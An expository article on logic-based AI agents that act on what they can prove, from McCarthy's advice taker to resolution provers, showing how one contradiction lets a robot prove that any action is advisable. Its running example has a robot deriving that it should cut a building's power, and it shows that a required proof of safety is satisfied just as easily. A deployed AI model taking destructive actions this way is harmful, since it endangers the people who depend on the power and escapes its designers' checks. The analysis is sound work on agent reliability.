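# Inconsistent knowledge bases and explosion in agents that act on proofs

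## Agents that act on what they can prove

Logical AI is an approach to building agents, which are robots or programs that choose their own actions. The agent stores what it knows as sentences in a formal logic and decides what to do by proving that a certain action will serve its goals. The approach goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), first presented at a conference in 1958, he proposed the advice taker, a program that would draw conclusions from a list of premises and carry out any conclusion that had the form of a command.

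In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, every sentence follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. If the sentences stored in an agent that uses this logic contradict each other anywhere, then "this action is advisable" follows for every action the agent could take. This can happen even if the program has no bugs, since one false sentence that contradicts the others is enough. Researchers have developed several defenses. An agent can check for contradictions before it acts, give up some of its beliefs, record why it holds each one, reason in a logic without explosion, or refuse to act on conclusions that conflict with part of its knowledge.

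### Knowledge bases and proofs

A knowledge base is the finite set of sentences that an agent stores and reasons from. A robot that has to get through a doorway might store only Open(door) and the rule Open(door) → Should(enter), where Should(a) means "action a is advisable now".

A knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation that makes the whole knowledge base true. The robot's two sentences entail Should(enter) because no situation makes both of them true and Should(enter) false. An agent cannot check all possible situations, but it can construct a proof, which is a list of sentences, each either taken from the knowledge base or obtained from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference. The best-known rule is modus ponens: from P and P → Q, infer Q. With it, the robot can derive Should(enter) from Open(door) and its rule in a single step.

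Proofs manipulate symbols, while entailment concerns truth, so a proof shows that a conclusion is entailed only if the inference rules are sound. Sound rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes this as a guarantee that deductions preserve truth. Modus ponens is sound, but the rule "from P → Q and Q, infer P" is not. Rain makes the doorstep wet, for example, but a wet doorstep may be due to a garden hose. The section *Propositional Definite Clauses* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook adds the converse property, completeness. A proof procedure is complete if it can prove everything that the knowledge base entails.

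Finally, a set of sentences is consistent if nobody can prove both a sentence and its negation from it. The set containing Open(door) and ¬Open(door), where ¬ means "not", is inconsistent. In many sets the inconsistency is harder to see. *Soundness and Completeness*, a page of notes on logic, gives three formulas that one can read as: the front door or the back door is open; the back door is not open; if the front door is open, so is the back door. None of these is the negation of another. But the first two imply that the front door is open, and the third then implies that the back door is open, which contradicts the second.

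### Getting to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the advice taker with a small problem. A man sitting at his desk at home wants to go to the airport, and his car is at home too. The program has to deduce that he should walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

McCarthy numbers the premises up to 17. The first few give locations: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), and two more that put the home and the airport in the county. The relation "at" is transitive, so whatever is at the desk is also at home. If I am at one place in a walkable area, I can walk to any other place in it. Similarly, I can drive between places in a drivable area if I am at the car. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. By another rule, I am at a place after going to it. The goal is a further sentence, want(at(I, airport)).

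The last three premises have nothing to do with airports. Premise 15 introduces canachult(x, y, z), which holds if, whenever x is true, the agent can do y and y will ultimately bring about z. Premise 16 chains two such steps into a program, prog(y, u), which consists of doing y and then u. Premise 17 turns a goal and an achievable plan into a command:

x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

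In words, if x is true now, doing y and then z from here would bring about w, and the agent wants w, then the agent should do y. The proof is roughly as follows.

1. The desk and the car are both within the walkable home, so at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking)).
2. The home and the airport are both within the drivable county, so at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving)).
3. The rule about going supplies the effects: after the walk I am at the car, and after the drive I am at the airport.
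4. Premise 15 combines ability and effect. The walk leads from at(I, desk) to at(I, car), and the drive leads from at(I, car) to at(I, airport).
5. Premise 16 joins the two into a plan that leads from the desk to the airport.
6. Premise 17 applies, with at(I, desk) as x, the walk as y, the drive as z and at(I, airport) as w. The conclusion is do(go(desk, car, walking)).

"The deduction of the last proposition initiates action," McCarthy wrote. The program obeys, and then the cycle starts over: deduce from a list of premises, obey whatever commands come out, deduce again. The command to run this very cycle is among those that the program can derive and obey. Only the first step of the plan comes out as a command, so the drive has to wait for a later round, when the man is at the car. (McCarthy had not quite finished here. Premise 17 expects a plan with two parts, and he left for later the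 details of treating a single remaining action as a one-step program.)

### The act rule

Premise 17 is a sentence in the knowledge base, and a sentence by itself moves nothing. The part of the program that obeys is a separate thing, and its general form is short:

If the knowledge base proves Should(a), perform a.

This is the act rule. In the 1958 design, do(y) serves as Should(y). McCarthy's later working note *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983) uses "should" explicitly. One of its axioms states that an action is advisable in a situation if the agent wants something in that situation and the action would bring it about.

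The act rule does not depend on which premises the proof used or where those premises came from. It also does not require the agent to check for a proof of ¬Should(a).

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gives the fullest early version of an agent that acts on what it can prove. It describes a "reasoning program" that searches for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem, then executes the strategy if it finds one. It also describes a simpler machine, the Missouri program, which does no searching. An experimenter presents it with a proof, step by step, and the program checks the steps. Once the steps establish that it ought to do something, it does it. The Missouri program is little more than the act rule, so it shows clearly that the machine is responsible only for checking the steps, while someone else is responsible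 for the premises.

McCarthy (1999), in *A Lot of Concepts*, credits Cordell Green with implementing such an agent in 1969, but says it was very slow. He notes that faster successors, such as the planning system STRIPS, gained speed by limiting the generality of the facts a robot could take into account.

### Sound inference and true premises

An agent with an act rule does the right thing if its inference is sound and its premises are true. These two conditions are easy to confuse, and the audience at Teddington argued over the distinction.

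The sharpest critic, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, objected in *Discussion of the Paper* to treating "at" as transitive. If being at something means being in its immediate neighborhood, then the relation is not transitive, since otherwise everything would be in the immediate neighborhood of everything else. He granted that people often reach right conclusions from false premises, but thought it "bad advice" to let a machine do so consistently. McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a sub-place. This answer does not quite work because a man who sits at his desk does not occupy a sub-place of the desk, as Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues pointed out decades later in *Getting to the Airport*. They accept Bar-Hillel's objection and repair the premise by letting "desk" stand for the desk's surroundings.

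Bar-Hillel also found it incredible that a machine could arrive at "Walk from your desk to your car!" by sound deduction. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, or whether one could cancel the flight. The command does follow given premise 17, so the objection fails if taken literally. But the taxi example casts doubt on premise 17 itself, which makes it advisable to start on any plan that would work, however expensive. McCarthy conceded as much in *Axioms for the airport problem*, where he noted the objection that his axioms recommend every action that will achieve the goal. Lifschitz and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a plan is a provable consequence of the problem. They argue that a plan satisfies the statement of a problem as a number satisfies an equation, and that several plans may do so.

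Oliver Selfridge, another AI pioneer who was present, thought the worry was misplaced. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and he wanted to know only whether the program could be made to work. McCarthy replied more carefully that he meant the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee its premises.

That division seems right, but it leaves the agent more exposed than the reply suggests. A logician can prove that a set of inference rules is sound, but no one can prove in advance that the next sentence someone adds to the knowledge base will be true. Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. The sentences in an inconsistent knowledge base cannot all be true together, so the guarantee never applies.

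Consistency is a weaker requirement than truth, since a set of true sentences is always consistent but the sentences in a consistent set can all be false. A robot whose only false belief is that a door is open will walk into the door, but that belief doesn't give it a proof that it should jump out of the window. If it stores both Open(door) and ¬Open(door), however, it can use classical logic to prove that it should jump.

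### How contradictions get in

The airport premises cannot contradict each other because none of them contains a negation. They would all be true in a world where every predicate held of everything. The language in *Propositional Definite Clauses* is similarly safe because it cannot express that an apple has not been eaten. But a robot that works around doors needs to record when a door is not open, and once an agent can store negative sentences, contradictions become possible.

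Contradictions also become likely because of what McCarthy regarded as the advice taker's main advantage. People would improve its behavior just by making statements to it, and they would need little or no knowledge of what it already knew. His later essay *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* again lists it as a virtue of logical sentences that the person supplying a fact need not understand much about the program that receives it. But a person who does not know what is in a knowledge base cannot tell whether a new sentence contradicts it.

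An agent can receive contradictory information from its sensors or from people. The reasoning program of McCarthy and Hayes takes in information through television cameras, microphones, and teletypes, which people can use to tell it things. Suppose a robot's camera yields Open(door) while a contact switch on the door frame yields ¬Open(door), perhaps because of glare on the lens or dirt in the switch. If the robot stores both readings as plain sentences, it has a contradiction. The same can happen if the caretaker types that the door is open and the night guard types that it is not. Both may be honest, and they may even be thinking of different doors.

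Facts also go out of date. The premise at(I, desk) doesn't specify a time, and the advice taker's first action makes it false. Lifschitz and colleagues' version of the problem includes the principle that nobody is in two separate regions at once. If an agent with that principle walked to the car and kept the old premise, at(I, desk) would contradict at(I, car). *Axioms for the airport problem* avoids this by attaching a situation to each changeable fact, so that the man is at the desk in the initial situation, s0, and elsewhere later. This handles changes that the agent causes or observes, but not changes it misses, such as somebody closing a door after the agent has looked.

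Badly written rules also cause inconsistency, and experts are as prone to writing them as anyone else. In the same note, McCarthy remarks that his axiom about walking is incompatible with the transitivity of "at", and leaves the reader to work out why. The axiom about driving has a simpler fault. After a drive to the airport, its first part places the car at the airport, but its last part leaves everything except the driver where it was before. The car is not the driver, so it must have been at the airport before the drive. If the knowledge base also contains the true fact that the car was not there, it is inconsistent.

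A rule that is nearly always correct can also lead to a contradiction. McCarthy and Hayes have a rule that someone who dials the number of a friend who is at home gets into conversation with the friend. They then list what might prevent it, including a misprinted directory entry and a telephone system that is out of order. If someone kept the first rule unchanged and added that no conversation can take place when the telephone system is out of order, the two rules would produce a contradiction when a person dialed a friend at home during a breakdown. McCarthy and Hayes hoped to avoid this by weakening such rules to what "normally" happens, which makes the conclusions only probable. They expected that a program would still sometimes derive both "probably P" and "probably not P", and they wrote that this should start a search for a contradiction, but warned that their ideas on the subject were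 very tentative.

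## How one contradiction makes every action provable

Imagine a robot that delivers mail in an office building. It can enter a room or wait in the corridor, and because it also helps the maintenance staff, it can cut the power to the whole floor. It comes to a door. Its camera reports that the door is open, but the door log, an electronic record of every opening and closing, reports that it is not. The robot stores both reports, and it already has two rules from an engineer:

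- Open (from the camera)
- ¬Open (from the door log)
- Open → Should(enter)
- ¬Open → Should(wait)

Open is short for Open(door). None of these sentences mentions cut_power.

Modus ponens yields Should(enter) from the camera's report and Should(wait) from the log's. The robot cannot do both at once, but each action would make sense if the report behind it were correct. The robot can also prove that it should cut the power, which would make no sense whichever report was correct.

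### A proof in four lines

1. Open (premise, from the camera)
2. ¬Open (premise, from the door log)
3. Open ∨ Should(cut_power) (disjunction introduction, from line 1)
4. Should(cut_power) (disjunctive syllogism, from lines 3 and 2)

The symbol ∨ means "or", in the sense that allows both. Disjunction introduction is the rule "from P, infer P ∨ Q", where Q can be any sentence. It is sound because an "or" sentence is true whenever at least one of its parts is. Disjunctive syllogism, which is also sound, is the rule "from P ∨ Q and ¬P, infer Q". People use it when they know their keys are in the coat or the car, find the coat empty, and go to the car. Under the act rule, the robot does whatever the knowledge base proves advisable, so it cuts the power once it reaches line 4.

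The proof looks like a trick, roughly because it uses line 3 even though line 2 contradicts line 1, the robot's only reason for line 3. Someone looking for keys can still believe "coat or car" after finding the coat empty, because they have a separate reason, such as a memory of driving home. Without a separate reason, a sensible person would drop line 3. Classical proofs have no step for dropping a line, and adding a premise never takes a conclusion away.

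The proof uses neither of the engineer's rules, so writing them more carefully would not have helped. The same steps would prove any other sentence in place of Should(cut_power).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, although it is now usually named after C. I. Lewis. The same article says that nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. Tkaczyk's *The Principle of Explosion in the Stoic Logic* (2024) argues that the Stoics' logic was already explosive, since its rules let one derive every sentence from a sentence and its negation. Both could be right, because a logic may have consequences that none of its users noticed or approved of.

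### Why there is no counterexample

Both inference rules are valid by the classical standard. Showing that the robot's knowledge base does not entail Should(cut_power) would require a situation in which all four stored sentences are true and Should(cut_power) is false. No such situation exists, because Open and ¬Open cannot both be true. Should(cut_power) is therefore true in every situation that makes the knowledge base true, because there are none, just as a landlord without tenants can truthfully say that all his tenants have paid.

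Changing the proof rules does not solve the problem if the procedure remains complete for classical logic. An inconsistent knowledge base entails every sentence, so any such procedure can prove Should(cut_power).

### Other routes to the same conclusion

The second well-known proof, which does not use "or", is a proof by contradiction. In this method, one assumes the opposite of what one wants to prove and derives a contradiction.

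1. Suppose ¬Should(cut_power).
2. The knowledge base still contains Open and ¬Open, so there is a contradiction.
3. The supposition must therefore be false: ¬¬Should(cut_power).
4. By double negation elimination, which removes a pair of "not"s, Should(cut_power).

The rule requires only that a contradiction follow from the supposition together with the other premises. It therefore applies here, even though the other premises already yield a contradiction without the supposition.

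The computer scientist Carl Hewitt lists both of these routes and two more in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration* (Hewitt 2008). One of the additional two uses contraposition, which says that if Q follows from P, then ¬P follows from ¬Q. Because the robot has Open, it can infer Open from any further premise, including ¬Should(cut_power). By contraposition, Should(cut_power) follows from ¬Open. The robot also has ¬Open, so it can prove Should(cut_power).

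The other uses the law of excluded middle, by which every sentence or its negation holds. Applied to the compound sentence Open ∨ Should(cut_power), and rearranged by standard equivalences, the law yields

Open ∨ ¬Open ∨ Should(cut_power).

The log's report eliminates the first part and the camera's report eliminates the second. Only Should(cut_power) is left.

If the engineer deletes disjunction introduction from the prover, the four-line proof fails at line 3, but the other three routes remain. If the engineer deletes disjunctive syllogism instead, proof by contradiction and contraposition still work. Intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic, lacks both double negation elimination and excluded middle, but it is still explosive because the four-line proof works in it unchanged.

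Removing one rule sometimes works, but only partly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's system for classical logic, disjunctive syllogism is not a basic rule, and deriving it requires double negation elimination. Without double negation elimination, the system cannot get from the contradiction to Should(cut_power). However, it can still prove ¬¬Should(cut_power), and by the same method it can prove the negation of any other sentence. This is still dangerous. If the engineer had also written the sensible-looking rule ¬Occupied(floor) → Should(cut_power), the robot could prove ¬Occupied(floor) from the disagreement about the door and then derive Should(cut_power) by modus ponens.

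Hewitt's solution, Direct Logic, keeps disjunctive syllogism but gives up several other rules. He presents it as classical logic without proof by contradiction, and adding that rule back does restore classical logic. But he also has to leave out disjunction introduction and excluded middle, and restrict absorption, the law that P is equivalent to P ∧ (P ∨ Q), where ∧ means "and". With unrestricted absorption, the robot could rewrite Open as Open ∧ (Open ∨ Should(cut_power)), whose second half is line 3 of the original proof. Any paraconsistent logic, meaning a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every sentence, has to block all such alternative proofs.

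The two inferences in the four-line proof can also be far apart in time. Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (2009) describes a theorem prover that proves an "or" sentence and adds it to a shared store. A second prover later uses that sentence, though neither prover has detected the contradiction. In the door example, the robot might store Open ∨ Should(cut_power) in the morning as a harmless consequence of the camera's report. If someone deleted that report at noon, the knowledge base would be consistent again, but it would still prove Should(cut_power) from the stored sentence and the log.

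### Asking for a proof of safety

A cautious engineer might strengthen the act rule so that the robot performs an action only if the knowledge base proves both Should(a) and Safe(a), where Safe(a) means that the action will harm nobody. The robot can meet this condition by repeating the proof with a different sentence on the right:

3. Open ∨ Safe(cut_power) (disjunction introduction, from line 1)
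4. Safe(cut_power) (disjunctive syllogism, from lines 3 and 2)

The agent could just as easily prove that a supervisor has approved the action. It could also prove that its knowledge base is consistent, if its language could express that claim. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, would accept all of these proofs because every step is correct.

The robot can also prove ¬Should(cut_power) and ¬Safe(cut_power), but the strengthened act rule doesn't require it to check for them. The engineer could add a rule that the robot must refuse any action a for which it can prove ¬Should(a). This would protect the power supply, but the robot can also prove ¬Should(enter) and ¬Should(wait), so if it searched thoroughly, it would refuse every action.

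Real cases occur in software verification, where a verifier also tries to prove, from premises that a person wrote, that something is safe. *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (2012) describes a short piece of code that divides a number x by zero and whose specification requires x to be both less than zero and greater than zero. The verifier always reports that the code is correct. Without an additional analysis, the error is discovered only if another part of the program calls this code, because the caller cannot supply a number that is both negative and positive. The robot's situation is worse because it stores Open and ¬Open as facts, which nobody has to establish before it uses them.

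Verification also has a later safeguard that the robot lacks. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) observes that an inconsistent specification makes every property provable, and that the development tools it considers do not check for even trivial inconsistencies, such as a number that must equal both 0 and 1. This is partly because developers intend to produce a working program, and they will eventually find the mistake because an inconsistent specification cannot be implemented. A robot with an act rule has no such stage, because the proof itself triggers the action.

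Contradictory premises can also survive a careful reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check. One of its formal statements came from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. A translation of that statement back into ordinary language passed as faithful, but a review of the proof then found that the statement's assumptions about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals contradicted each other. The project now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still goes through, it would prove any conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The robot's proof has this defect, since all four lines remain valid whatever sentence replaces Should(cut_power).

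### A single false belief

Now suppose that the door log sends no report and the camera wrongly reports that the door is open. The robot stores only Open and its two rules, so it bumps into the closed door. But it cannot prove Should(cut_power), because everything it has stored could be true without it being advisable to cut the power. This would be the case if the door were open and entering were the only action the robot should take.

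A theorem William Craig published in 1957 shows that this is no accident. As *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) states the theorem, if one sentence entails another, then some sentence, called an interpolant, follows from the first, entails the second, and uses only vocabulary the two share. For example, "there is a cat, and all cats are big and green" entails "there is something big that is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "there is a big cat", which contains neither "green" nor "dog".

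In the robot example, we can treat Open, Should(enter), Should(wait) and Should(cut_power) as four separate letters with no inner structure. The first three occur only in the knowledge base and the last only in the conclusion, so an interpolant could contain no letters. It would have to be "always true" or "always false". It can't be "always true", because Should(cut_power) would then be a logical truth, which it isn't. It can be "always false" only if the knowledge base is contradictory. A consistent knowledge base that doesn't contain Should(cut_power) therefore cannot imply it, even if many of its sentences are false.

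The same reasoning applies within a larger knowledge base. *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing* (Makinson, 2009) describes Rohit Parikh's method of rewriting a set of beliefs as the smallest possible parts that share no letters. Given those beliefs, two sentences are relevant to each other if they share a letter or if both share letters with the same part, ignoring letters that don't affect a sentence's meaning. If the robot also has rules about a boiler, and nothing connects the boiler to the door, then the two belong to different parts. As long as all the beliefs together are consistent, a false belief about the door cannot change what the robot can prove about the boiler alone. The definition covers only consistent beliefs, because a contradiction about the door would make every sentence about the boiler provable.

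A single sentence can be relevant to a great many actions. McCarthy's premise 17, for example, makes it advisable to start on any plan that would work, so it is relevant to every plan. If an engineer stored the false sentence "every action is advisable", the knowledge base might remain consistent, but it would prove Should(cut_power), as the contradictory one does. However, someone would have to write a sentence about all actions, whereas the two reports were only about a door. Requiring the extra proof of safety would also help here, because Safe(cut_power) doesn't follow from the engineer's sentence.

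An overly general rule can have effects that look like explosion, and Hewitt seems to confuse the two in an example based on Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. His premises include that whoever is sane is obligated to fly, that whoever is neither obligated to fly nor flying is sane, that the airman Yossarian is sane, and that the moon is not obligated to fly. The premises are inconsistent, since they imply both that Yossarian flies and that he does not, and Hewitt points out that in classical logic they also imply that the moon flies an aircraft. That conclusion does not depend on the contradiction about Yossarian. If the moon did not fly, it would be sane by the second premise and so obligated to fly by the first, which it is not. Without the premise that Yossarian is sane, the rest are consistent and still imply that the moon flies. The second premise makes sense for airmen, but as written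 it applies to everything.

### Contradictions under a supposition

A consistent agent can also run into a contradiction when it considers actions it will not take. Suppose the robot's beliefs are consistent and imply that it will wait. To work out what would happen if it entered, it temporarily assumes "I enter", which contradicts what it knows. Everything follows under that assumption, so it can prove both "if I enter, the ceiling falls down" and "if I enter, the ceiling stays up". The contradiction affects only these "if" sentences, so once the robot drops the assumption, it has not proved that the ceiling will fall or that Should(cut_power) holds.

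*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to explain how an agent that acts on proofs can make a bad decision. An agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five, and P would then be true. The first half would be true because the agent would get 5 dollars, and the second half would be true because a classical "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent can therefore prove, by examining its own program, that if P is provable,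 then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

None of this agent's beliefs are false, so checking them for contradictions would turn up nothing. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein notes that the problem can arise even with a sound proof system. It comes from a decision procedure that compares the action the agent takes with one it does not take. Fallenstein points out that an agent avoids the problem if it only has to prove "if I take this action, my goal is achieved" for the action it actually takes, since the "if" part is then true. Such an agent is still vulnerable to a contradiction in its knowledge base. If it stored both Open and ¬Open, it could prove that cutting the power would achieve its goal, whatever the goal was.

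## When a hidden contradiction changes what the agent does

The robot with contradictory reports about the door can prove that it should cut the power, but it will do so only if its program finds such a proof. That depends on which inference rules the engineer implemented, in what order the program tries them, and how long it searches before giving up. Two robots that store the same sentences can therefore behave differently, and one may work well for years despite the contradiction.

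### Rules that cannot deny anything

Some languages are too weak to express a contradiction. A definite clause is an if-then rule with one positive conclusion and no negation, such as Open → Should(enter). A plain fact such as Open also counts, as a rule without conditions. A set of definite clauses is always consistent because, like the airport premises, its clauses are all true in a situation where every atomic sentence is true. Bonacina (2022), in *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation*, a history of automated theorem proving, makes the more general point that this situation satisfies every "or" sentence with at least one positive part.

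The engineer cannot write ¬Open in this language, but could add a separate sentence, Closed, and the rule Closed → Should(wait). If the camera reports Open and the door log reports Closed, the robot can prove Should(enter) and Should(wait), but not Should(cut_power). It then enters or waits, depending on which proof it finds first. This is much better than cutting the power, but the robot cannot detect that anything is wrong. It would need the sentence "the door is not both open and closed" to do so, and that sentence contains a negation and would make the knowledge base inconsistent again.

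The advice taker's inference rule gave it some further protection. McCarthy expected the program to need only one rule, which combined modus ponens with substitution for variables. Suppose somebody typed Open, ¬Open and the engineer's two rules into such a program. It would derive Should(enter) and Should(wait) and then stop, because modus ponens cannot introduce an "or". But one more sentence would undo the protection:

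Open → (¬Open → Should(cut_power))

With this sentence, two applications of modus ponens yield Should(cut_power). A person might well think the sentence harmless, because it is true in every situation. Some textbook versions of classical logic have modus ponens as their only rule and include sentences of this kind among their axioms to compensate for the lack of other rules.

McCarthy also wanted the program to select a list of premises for each round of deduction, since deducing from everything it knew would take too long. A contradiction has an effect only when both halves are on the same list. He planned to file facts under the things they were about, so Open and ¬Open would probably end up on the same list. But a contradiction about the boiler would be unlikely to interfere with a trip to the airport.

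### Resolution and the empty clause

Many automated provers use resolution, a method that Alan Robinson published in 1965. It works on clauses, which consist of atomic sentences or their negations joined by "or". From P ∨ A and ¬P ∨ B, resolution infers A ∨ B. From P and ¬P, it infers the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction. To prove a query, the prover adds the query's negation to the knowledge base and searches for the empty clause.

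The robot's rules become clauses by rewriting "if P then Q" as ¬P ∨ Q. With the query Should(cut_power), the prover starts from these five lines:

1. Open (from the camera)
2. ¬Open (from the door log)
3. ¬Open ∨ Should(enter)
4. Open ∨ Should(wait)
5. ¬Should(cut_power) (the negated query)

Lines 1 and 2 yield the empty clause in one step. The prover does not use line 5, but if it treats any empty clause as success, it reports the query as proved, and the robot cuts the power.

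This happens even though resolution is in one respect weaker than ordinary proof. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that it cannot derive ¬p ∨ ¬q from ¬p, although ¬p implies it. For the same reason, it cannot derive Open ∨ Should(cut_power) from Open, which is a step in the four-line proof of explosion. But resolution is refutation complete, which means it can derive the empty clause from any set of clauses that cannot all be true. The robot's reports cannot all be true, so resolution can derive the empty clause from them whatever the query is.

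### Asking which action to take

An agent can ask a better question than "should I cut the power?". It can ask whether any action is advisable and, if so, which one. Cordell Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, describes a program called QA3 that answers such questions by attaching a marker to the negated query. For the robot, the negated query would be

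¬Should(a) ∨ ANSWER(a),

where a stands for any action. Resolving this with line 3 replaces a by "enter" and gives ¬Open ∨ ANSWER(enter). Resolving the result with line 1 gives ANSWER(enter). The search ends when a clause contains nothing but answer markers, and the marker names the action. By the same method, lines 4 and 2 give ANSWER(wait).

The prover can also combine the two rules without using either report, which gives ANSWER(enter) ∨ ANSWER(wait). Green's program gave this kind of answer when a user told it that Smith or Jones was at work and asked whether anyone was. It replied "yes" and added that it was Smith or Jones. For the robot, this is the most trustworthy of the three answers because it doesn't depend on a disputed report, but an act rule can't carry it out because it leaves open whether to enter or wait.

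None of these derivations leads to ANSWER(cut_power). According to the University at Buffalo's *Original ANSWER not informative enough*, a clause contains the ANSWER marker if and only if it descends from the query. The empty clause from lines 1 and 2 does not descend from the query, so it names no action, and an agent that performs only named actions will not act on it.

Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College note that the prover Otter normally stops as soon as it produces the empty clause. It might therefore stop with a proof but no answer, before finding either ANSWER(enter) or ANSWER(wait). A sensible engineer would treat this result as a warning, because it occurs only when the stored sentences contradict each other.

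### Searching from the query

Another way to avoid the unwanted refutation is to restrict which clauses the prover may combine. Under the set-of-support strategy, which Larry Wos designed in the 1960s, every resolution step must use the negated query or a clause derived from it. The University of Rochester's *Resolution Strategies* (2023) explains that people can usually be fairly sure their premises are consistent, and reasoning from consistent premises alone will never produce the empty clause, so the prover can skip that reasoning.

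With this restriction, the prover cannot resolve lines 1 and 2 with each other. It also cannot resolve line 5 with anything, since no other line mentions Should(cut_power). The search ends immediately, and the robot leaves the power on. The knowledge base still entails Should(cut_power), and the robot is safe because its prover is incomplete and misses this conclusion. Set of support finds every entailed conclusion only if the clauses outside the initial set of support can all be true together, and here they cannot.

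QA3 would describe this situation wrongly. It prints INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION when it fails to prove either a sentence or its negation without running out of time or space. Green argues that neither answer can then follow from the stored statements, because the strategy is complete, but both follow from the robot's knowledge base. QA3 also relaxed the restriction slightly by allowing limited resolution among the clauses it had fetched from memory for a question. If a question brought in both reports, QA3 could therefore still resolve them against each other.

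A user's settings can make the same difference. Bonacina describes the core algorithm of Otter and many later provers, which keeps two lists of clauses and always combines a clause from the second list with clauses from the first. If the user puts the axioms on the first list and the negated query on the second, the prover never combines two of the original axioms. If the user puts everything on the second list, the prover performs all possible inferences, including the one from Open and ¬Open.

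Set of support blocks conclusions that have nothing to do with the query, but a contradiction can also do harm through rules that do concern it. Suppose the engineer adds three rules about a room whose door has an electric lock:

- Open → Occupied (people leave the door open while they are inside)
- ¬Open → Locked (the door locks when it closes)
- Occupied ∧ Locked → Should(cut_power) (cutting the power releases the lock)

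The camera's report yields Occupied, the log's report yields Locked, and together they yield Should(cut_power). A prover using set of support finds this proof by working backward from the query. A program that has only modus ponens and can join two facts with "and" finds it too. Each rule is reasonable, and neither report alone would lead to a power cut. A weak prover therefore protects the robot from arbitrary conclusions, but not from conclusions that combine incompatible reports.

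### A contradiction out of reach

Before the engineer added the last of these rules, the contradiction about the door could not affect the power supply under the set-of-support strategy. The two reports might have been in the knowledge base for weeks. With the new rule, the robot cuts the power the next time it considers doing so, even though the rule is not false and contradicts nothing.

A limit on the search can delay the effect further. Working backward from ¬Should(cut_power), the prover needs five resolution steps, one for each of the three rules and two reports. If the engineer allows only four, it finds no proof. Green and Raphael, in *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems*, describe a predecessor of QA3 that had a similar limit and a command, CONTINUE, that raised it after the program failed to find an answer. If the robot had this command, a user who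 typed it would cause the robot to cut the power. The robot could also cut the power under the four-step limit if it had stored Occupied and Locked while answering earlier questions, because the proof would then take only three steps.

The order of search also affects whether a prover finds the contradiction. A breadth-first prover tries all one-step proofs, then all two-step proofs, and so on. Without set of support, it derives the empty clause from Open and ¬Open in the first round, whatever the query. If the robot checks its actions one at a time in alphabetical order, it therefore gets a proof for cut_power first and never checks enter or wait. A depth-first prover follows one line of reasoning as far as it will go. According to the University of Rochester notes, such a prover can follow an endless line and miss a proof that exists, so it might never find the contradiction.

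Engineers usually want a prover to be complete and fast, but both qualities make a hidden contradiction more dangerous. A prover with refutation-complete inference rules and a fair search plan finds a refutation whenever one exists, so it will eventually derive the empty clause from an inconsistent knowledge base. According to course notes from the University of Miami, this requires unlimited time and memory, so resolution is incomplete in practice. These limits offer some protection, but how much depends on the hardware. With a faster processor, a contradiction that never mattered before could cause a power cut, even if the knowledge base and the program stay the same.

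### Turing's falling bridge

In 1939 Alan Turing attended the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics. Wittgenstein did not think that a contradiction in a system of calculation was a special cause for alarm. He thought that people who were worried by it could decide not to draw any conclusions from it. Turing objected that one could still "get any conclusion which one liked without going through the contradiction", and that a bridge might fall down if engineers used an inconsistent system to design it.

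Wittgenstein replied that a bridge falls down either because the engineers have a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or because somebody has miscalculated. "If a contradiction may lead you into trouble, so may anything," he said. The philosopher Charles Chihara later objected that Wittgenstein had overlooked a third possibility, in which the data are right and the engineers follow the rules, but the rules are bad.

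*Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) defends Wittgenstein. If the engineers have given up explosion, then anyone who derives an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction has broken a rule, and a careful check of the calculation will find the mistake. If they have instead derived both F = ma and F ≠ ma by legitimate steps, then F ≠ ma is false of the forces on the bridge, and the damage results from that false statement rather than from the contradiction.

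The first half of this defense does not help a robot that uses classical logic. The robot's logic still allows explosion, so it breaks no rule when it proves Should(cut_power), and rechecking the proof would find no error. Matthíasson's argument supports changing the robot's logic first and only then leaving the contradiction alone.

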